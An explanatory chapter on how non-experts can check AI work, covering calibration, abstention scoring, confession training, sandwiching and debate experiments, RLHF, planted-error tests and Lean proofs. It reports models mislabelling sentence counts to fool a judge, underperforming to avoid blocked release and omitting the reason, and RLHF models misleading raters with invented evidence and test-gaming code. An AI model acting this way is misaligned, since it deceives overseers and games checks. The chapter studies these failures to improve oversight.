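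Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%, because they expressed high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. A model's stated confidence can also be reliable only at the high end of the scale. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (2026), Samira Islam had a model called Jev sort customers' messages into 77 types. Answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44%.

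Islam then used 50 messages with known answers to rescale Jev's confidence, which cut the calibration error by a third. An organisation could do the same with its own AI system, so it may need an expert for 50 answers instead of thousands. But the correction would apply only to similar questions. It would also take a lawyer much longer to settle 50 disputed points of welfare law than it takes a bank's support staff to label 50 messages about lost cards.

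### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the model can't work it out from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

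Developers could train the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

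Results from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show how misleading such scores can be. The *Nature* paper, a revised version of Kalai and colleagues' work, reports both models' results on 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of this table is calculated from the others.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score per 100 questions if each error costs 3 points | −46 | −210 |

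By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The expected score then depends on how likely the answer is to be right:

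- at 90%, it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the system should answer;
- at 75%, it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so answering and abstaining are equally good;
- at 60%, it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the system should abstain.

An overseer can instruct an AI system to follow the same rule. Choosing the threshold requires judging how much harm a mistake would do, and the overseer may know that better than a specialist does.

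Stating the scoring rule helps, but the models don't follow it well. In a February 2026 test by the *Nature* paper's team, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 got the same questions and were told how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The test's incentives can't explain these scores, because it now rewarded abstaining. The models must have misjudged their chances or kept a tendency to answer that they learned in training.

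The researchers also tried a procedure that anyone could use. They had each model answer twice, asked it whether the two answers were consistent, and treated the question as unanswered if they weren't. With a 1-point penalty for each mistake, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The procedure can't catch an error that the model makes both times, just as agreement between Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers couldn't catch an error they shared.

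### Abstention in newer models

Newer models know more and are better at declining to answer, though not equally. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that refuses every question gets 0. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

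Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably even larger than it looks.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the remaining 9%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. About one in eight of its full answers was wrong, and an overseer who treated only refusals as warnings would have accepted all of these wrong answers.

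Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. A low rate can mislead, because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer almost everything. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knew few of the answers. An overseer comparing systems needs to know both how often each system is right and how often it is wrong.

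### Admitting missed instructions

A model may also fail by ignoring an instruction or taking a shortcut, and then present the work as complete. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 to report such failures. After the model has answered, a further instruction asks for a "confession" with three parts:

1. a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including implied ones;
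2. an assessment of whether it met each one, with evidence;
3. a list of any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by reporting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts didn't all match. In its confession, the model then reported that it had not met the requirement. Someone with no idea how to judge the letter could confirm this by counting words.

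Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking a solution then earns more reward on average. If the model lies about this in its confession, it again has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. If it confesses honestly, it can easily show how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for faults. Honesty earns more reward on average than lying if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

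An experiment with the sentence-counting task supports this. OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with false labels. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, which still became more accurate as training continued. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it failed.

Across OpenAI's tests, the chance that the model disobeyed an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it disobeyed. It confessed to about 91% of violations if it disobeyed in half of its answers, but only 56% if it disobeyed in one in ten. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour, which suggests that violations were common, but the average alone doesn't show how common.

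Most of the missed failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. A confession is therefore more useful against shortcuts than against honest errors. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer the overseer's questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Training made results worse on one test, which checked whether models deliberately underperform. The model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After training, it was less likely to confess fully. Most of its incomplete confessions admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason. An overseer would learn that the answers were wrong but might attribute them to a lack of ability.

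### How readers respond to doubt

Even an accurate flag doesn't help readers who misunderstand it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed people AI answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities were much better calibrated than the readers' estimates, but the standard explanations didn't convey this information about which answers to doubt.

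The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers in Kumar and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they took long Wikipedia articles to be genuine.

The study used older models, and its participants judged one answer at a time. A person reading a long report has to decide which of many flags to follow up. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, of which 20 are false, and the system flags 120 claims, including 18 of the false ones. The system has caught 90% of the false claims, but only 15% of the flagged claims are false. There is about a 20% chance that the first ten flags the overseer checks will all be false alarms (0.85¹⁰), and the overseer may well stop there.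 Testers of Snapshot Serengeti's "I don't know" button overused it, much as this system overuses flags.

An overseer can ask the system to rank its claims from least to most certain, then check the least certain first. If each check takes five minutes and the overseer has two hours, they can check 24 claims. This works even if the system's stated probabilities are all too high, as long as the order is roughly right.

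### Auditing the unflagged claims

Ranking claims by the system's confidence doesn't help catch a false claim that the system rates as certain. If a mistake is common in a model's training text, the model may repeat it with high confidence and not flag it.

A system could also learn to flag uncertainty in ways that don't harm its reputation. Suppose that eight claims in a report are true and two are made up. If the system marks all ten as 80% likely, it is perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities don't help the overseer find the two false claims. A better score for this purpose averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. Marking every claim 80% scores 0.16, while marking the true claims 95% and the false ones 20% scores 0.01.

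Confessions have a similar weakness, because a model can list several small faults and omit a serious one. Suppose the judge would notice the omission 2% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account and penalize it 10% of the time. If the two penalties are equal, the model would be penalized less on average for omitting the fault. Making the penalty for an omission six times as large would reverse this, since 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Testers can also plant faults, such as a missing file, and see whether the model reports them.

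The most general way to find errors that the system failed to flag is to audit a random sample of its unflagged claims, as with sentences that pass an automated checker. If an overseer checks 60 of them and none fails, the failure rate among unflagged claims is probably below 5%. Having the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks without a failure, which may be more claims than one report contains. The overseer must keep the choice of claims hidden from the system.

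Audits can also change what a system learns if its developer uses the results in training. Under the rule with a 75% threshold, the system should lose 3 points for each wrong claim. If auditors check only one unflagged claim in ten, they would have to deduct 30 points for each error they find to keep the expected penalty for a wrong claim at 3 points.

Checking whether sources support the unflagged claims will still miss confident errors that the sources share. Finding those errors takes a specialist, who would judge the sampled claims directly without seeing how confident the system was. A specialist who has time to check only 20 claims can't confirm that a report of 200 is correct, but checking 20 claims from each of 15 reports would give a sample of 300, enough to estimate how often unflagged claims are wrong.

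## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

Researchers have also tested non-expert oversight directly by giving people questions they can't answer themselves, along with an AI system that knows more than they do but makes mistakes. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count both the mistakes people catch and the correct answers people reject.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on a model that is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Cotra called this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts use the model to do the task, without help from specialists or anything specialists have written. They stop when they believe the results are reliable, and specialists then grade the work. For example, people with no medical training might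 try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would grade the advice. If a method keeps working under these conditions, that is some reason to trust it on tasks that no specialist could grade.

Anthropic ran the first test, a simplified one, in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced specialists. One group of five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a collection based on short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

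| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined answer of four people using the model | 78% | 86% |
| Specialists or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. But Anthropic dropped one participant from each group for doing far better than the rest without help, so each figure comes from only four people. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which an overseer in practice would not. They were overconfident too, since the group's combined confidence reached 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

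The people given the story questions devised their own checking procedure. They asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, or searched the story for an unusual word the model had used, and then read that passage. This support check was possible because they had access to the story.

### Knowing when to defer

The exam questions came with no text to search, so the gain there needs another explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for one in Anthropic's transcripts. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and that they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the cross-examination was irrelevant, and that some of the gain came from a simple rule of trusting your own answer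 if you know it and otherwise accepting the model's.

The arithmetic fits surprisingly well. Suppose that people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They will score about 57% alone, as the participants did. Now suppose that, instead of guessing, they accept the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, which was this model's score when Anthropic simply asked it the questions. They will then score

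0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which matches the result for people using the model. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the others, so it shows only that the rule could explain the gain. The message counts are also open to another reading, since people probably ask more about harder questions.

If the rule explains the result, the participants did very little overseeing and improved on the model because they had some knowledge it lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

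### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

To remove this advantage, Recchia and colleagues prepared two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants guessed first, then questioned the model freely and answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

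Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answer every time would have given 75%. The model was initially wrong on 192 questions, one per person, and participants got 72 of those right (about 38%). But they also did not accept roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers, so they lost more by doubting the model than they gained. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant no longer had an error to find. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies.

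Reading arguments for both sides made no clear difference overall (73% with them, 69% without). In an unplanned analysis, it did help on the questions the model had gotten wrong.

The second study gave people more time and evidence from outside the model. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant:

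1. estimated how likely each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, having learned that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. revised the estimate;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave a final estimate.

About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one case, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the version with the word *klaku*, and its first research question was what *klaku* means, which anyone could look up in a Lojban dictionary.

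Participants who had the research questions averaged 73% accuracy, and those who didn't averaged 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person did no better than accepting every answer without checking it. Specialists later reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the research questions, so a misunderstanding in one could easily carry over to the other.

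Recchia and colleagues attribute much of the failure to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. This also happened in a later wave of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and considered declaring it 100% certain. Another wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

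Some increase in confidence is reasonable, though, even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose that every answer contains ten statements and that a wrong answer has one false statement among them. Someone who checks three at random will miss the false one 70% of the time. If 75% of answers are right to begin with, finding no fault should raise confidence to

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%

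So the increase alone doesn't prove bias. The participants' notes are better evidence, because they show people treating a search that found nothing as if it had settled the question. Checking the one statement on which the two answers differ is much more informative than confirming several that both sides would accept.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73% too. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that reading the AI's answer first displaced people's own research instead of adding to it.

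### Debates with verified quotations

People may not look hard for faults in an answer they are inclined to believe, but an opponent would. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and they hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Two later experiments tested this on QuALITY stories, with judges who could not read the story. Two debaters who could read it each defended one of two answers, using short quotations as support. Software confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

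In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues mostly used members of New York University's debating team to stand in for future AI systems. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge then gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or lost a few points to hear another round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. Their software labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones.

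| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 54% | 76% |

A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The GPT-4 debaters in the 2023 study debated poorly. They quoted little and often repeated themselves, which may be why debate gave no advantage there.

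Software confirms the wording of a verified quotation, so the judge can skip that part of a support check. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on this verification. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a stowaway. One debater quotes the captain telling the police, "I had no idea anyone was down there." The software confirms that the quotation appears in the text. Two pages later, the captain admits to a friend that this was a lie. A judge with only one adviser may never learn of the second passage, but an opposing debater has a strong reason to quote it.

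Michael and colleagues found this kind of omission in their data. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Single advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, so debate's advantage probably came from the opponent rather than the amount of verified text. An opponent can help reveal omissions, which the existence and support checks can't find.

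Debate works only if the opponent is competent. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Khan and colleagues also found that when language models were the judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones.

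Fiction is a favourable test because a story can't be wrong about its own plot, whereas a medical paper can be quoted accurately and still be mistaken. The experiments also guaranteed that one debater had the right answer. If two AI systems had learned the same false belief, neither would quote evidence against it.

The single adviser in these studies is also easy to beat because it is wrong half the time, which real systems are not. If a system is right 95% of the time when it chooses its own answer, a judge who accepts everything it says will do better than a debate judge who is right 88% of the time. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that made this harder comparison, with weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but judges did better with it when the stronger model's own answer was wrong. In a 2025 study by Engels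 and colleagues, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a leading model that simply argued for its own choice. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported that they still knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

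### Training on human approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that get high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain mistakes, the model can earn high ratings by making those mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on QuALITY questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. For the QuALITY questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run tests.

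Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the story task, people approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The share of all their verdicts that were wrong rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained models defended wrong answers about stories with selective or invented evidence, or with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs had fewer of the faults that people usually look for and were harder to read. The evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, and the models learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues had encouraged this by rewarding the models for passing the two simplest tests available in the programming task. They chose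 that reward after watching how people checked programs, and it predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's.

The models were tiny by current standards, and three minutes is very little time to check a long story. But later work has found similar behaviour in larger systems. OpenAI's model learned to fool a judge that couldn't count words, and Bodkin and colleagues cite 2025 and 2026 reports of AI systems that faked tests or left programs incomplete.

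The same could happen to any fixed checking procedure. If a developer rewards a model for passing an organisation's citation checks, the model may learn to cite better, or it may learn which kinds of bad citation the checks miss. An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some problems cross so many fields that no single specialist can judge the whole answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest asking each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't heart disease.

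Their method applies to multiple-choice questions and assigns one specialist to each option. For every question, an organiser picks one specialist at random and asks only whether their option is the answer. Assuming that specialists don't make mistakes, a yes gives the organiser the full answer and a no rules out that option.

Rejections alone are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. A right answer never matches the rejected option. With *K* options, a wrong answer matches it once in every *K* − 1 cases on average. If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option, its accuracy is

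*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose there are four options and 300 rejections, and the system chose the rejected option 30 times. Then *q* is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

A rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the organiser needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that it takes 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A* rejections to match the precision of one full answer, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 80% of the time, that is 3.5 rejections with four options and 11 with ten.

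The method measures a system's overall accuracy much better than it finds particular mistakes. At 70% accuracy, the system in the example gave 90 wrong answers, but the rejections identified only 30 of them, or one third. With ten options, they would identify only one ninth. Specialists' mistakes also matter more than usual. If specialists wrongly rejected the system's correct answer on just three of the 300 questions, the estimate would fall by three percentage points.

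An organiser can follow these steps without expertise, but every label comes from an expert. The method also needs a list of possible answers, as Snapshot Serengeti's voting does, and a written report doesn't come with one.

### Testing whether overseers understand the work

By contrast, Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They are writing about AI companies, where models now produce most of the code, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help understood it less well.

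Their proposal is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people responsible for it explain it to the auditors without help from AI.
3. The auditors grade their understanding. They expect a thorough grasp of the design, of how the code behaves and of how the team did the work, and good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could.
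4. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has put the problem right.

The team passes if at least one member understands each important part. After repeated failures, the company would have to suspend the team's permission to release products and withdraw the affected releases.

Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce errors. A team can understand its work thoroughly and still share a mistaken belief about it. People could also prepare for an audit by having an AI coach them. The threat of an audit might still help, since earlier research found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision.

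The audits also depend on auditors who can recognise a bad explanation. They would be little use to the civil servant with the welfare report, who would fail an audit immediately. They suit organisations that already employ experts and want to stop them from approving work without reading it.

### Planting errors to test the overseer

Whichever method an organisation chooses, it can measure how well its overseers do by giving them work with known errors, much as Magnus did with Wikipedia's editors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions for this purpose to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban. Experts have checked which solutions are correct and, for most of the flawed ones, marked or described the error.

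The descriptions matter because an overseer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Someone who tosses a coin will reject about half of them without finding a single flaw. On one set of medical questions, the best AI model identified the actual error in 80% of flawed solutions, and a practising clinician in 34%. In some of the programming examples, the verdict on a piece of code is right but the reasons given for it are faulty. The best model found the fault in only 40% of these, and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another about these cases, so some of the marked answers may be debatable.

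A test also needs to include sound work, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every error. Lavinda (2026) proposes in *Known Good, Known Bad* to pair each sound case with a copy in which exactly one fact has been changed. In a small trial with laboratory results, the free version of ChatGPT noticed three of five altered facts when asked for a routine evaluation. It found the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised unfounded doubts about the sound case. The trial tested an AI checker, but the same pairs would work for testing people.

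Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an organisation adds 20 false claims to a report, and an overseer finds 12 of them along with 14 real errors. The overseer's catch rate is about 60%, so the report probably contained about 14 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 23 real errors, nine of which are still there. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the original number of real errors could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 39. The organisation must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the report.

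If all 20 planted claims cited books that don't exist, an overseer with a library catalogue would find every one, and the estimate of remaining real errors would wrongly be zero. Inventing sources is easy, but writing a plausible misreading of a legal rule takes a specialist. Wen and colleagues found that a test on artificial errors can mislead badly. A detector that had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write them did no better than chance on the errors Wen and colleagues' own models had learned through ordinary training.

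## Machine-checked proofs

The procedures described so far all miss some errors, and the people who use them can only estimate how many. Mathematicians can use software to check every step of a proof, and unless the software has a fault, it accepts no invalid step. But someone still has to confirm that the proof establishes what its readers think it does.

### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that people leave it to programs called proof checkers or proof assistants. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

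An author writes both the theorem's statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, from theorems that already have proofs, or from a few basic assumptions called axioms. De Moura's slides, *Lean*, give an example that takes two lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
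```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The second states that 3 is odd and gives a proof, which consists of the number 1 and an instruction to do the arithmetic. Lean then does the following:

1. It replaces "odd 3" with the definition, so the proof must supply a *k* for which 3 = 2*k* + 1.
2. It puts in the author's value, 1, which leaves 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
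3. It works out the right-hand side, gets 3, and accepts the proof.

If the author had offered 2 instead of 1, the last step would have been 3 = 5, and Lean would have rejected the proof.

Longer proofs cite earlier results, often from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. The kernel confirms that each cited theorem exists, states exactly what the step needs and has a proof of its own. That covers the existence, support and source-quality checks. The kernel also catches faulty reasoning from sound sources, which those three checks can't detect.

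### Why length and authorship don't matter

One false step can ruin a whole proof, so spot checks are of little use. If a proof has one bad step, someone who checks a random 5% of the steps has only a 5% chance of finding it. The kernel checks every step by the same rules. A long proof needs a bigger computer, though. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check a proof of 13 million lines, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

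The author's identity doesn't affect the kernel's check either. Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they use, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). These are the appraisals and credentials on Goldman's list. The kernel uses neither, and a persuasive style doesn't make it accept a bad proof.

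Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work machine checking could save. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. An organiser who accepted only Lean proofs could have rejected all of them without reading any. Expert review of Andrew Wiles's 1993 attempt was also slow. Several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

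### What AI systems formalised in 2026

Until recently, writing out every step of a proof took too much work for most people. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. This was the 13-million-line proof that Buzzard checked.

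Mathematicians already accepted Wiles's corrected proof, so the result was no surprise. The next large project, on the classification of finite simple groups, did find mistakes. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and roughly 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean proof.

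Most of the errors this exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But the team also had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, a 1986 proof of the theorem relied on a claim that is false for one group. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new result that closed the gap. The flawed proof had been in print for 40 years, although the classification itself was correct.

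In both projects, the AI systems formalised proofs that people had written. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem since 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, and so infeasible in practice for large cases. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean version but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found much of the written paper unclear. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

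Bodkin and colleagues argued that approving AI-written work is meaningless if the approver doesn't understand it. A formal proof is an exception if the only question is whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can follow.

### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose the two-line example contained a typo and defined "odd" as *n* = *k* + 1. Lean would accept a proof that 3 is odd, with *k* = 2, and also a proof that 4 is odd, with *k* = 3, because it doesn't check whether the definition matches what people mean by "odd".

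Some mistakes like this come to light when proofs fail. Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and the kernel will reject any attempted proof. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because a proof will pass. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open and solved problems written in Lean, once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which the coefficient of every power of *x* is odd. But in 3*x* + 1, the coefficient of *x*² is 0, which is even. Every polynomial has zero coefficients like this, so none met the definition, and any claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients would have been trivially true.

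In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a website that collects them. The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. For instance, can every large enough number be a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once? There are two versions:

- **The easier version** allows 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, which all equal 1. The available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Each is at most one more than the total of those before it, and a known result called Brown's criterion says that the sums then leave no gaps.
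- **The harder version** excludes the 1s and can exclude other small powers too. The list might start 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, so the sums miss 1 and 2, and that short argument no longer works.

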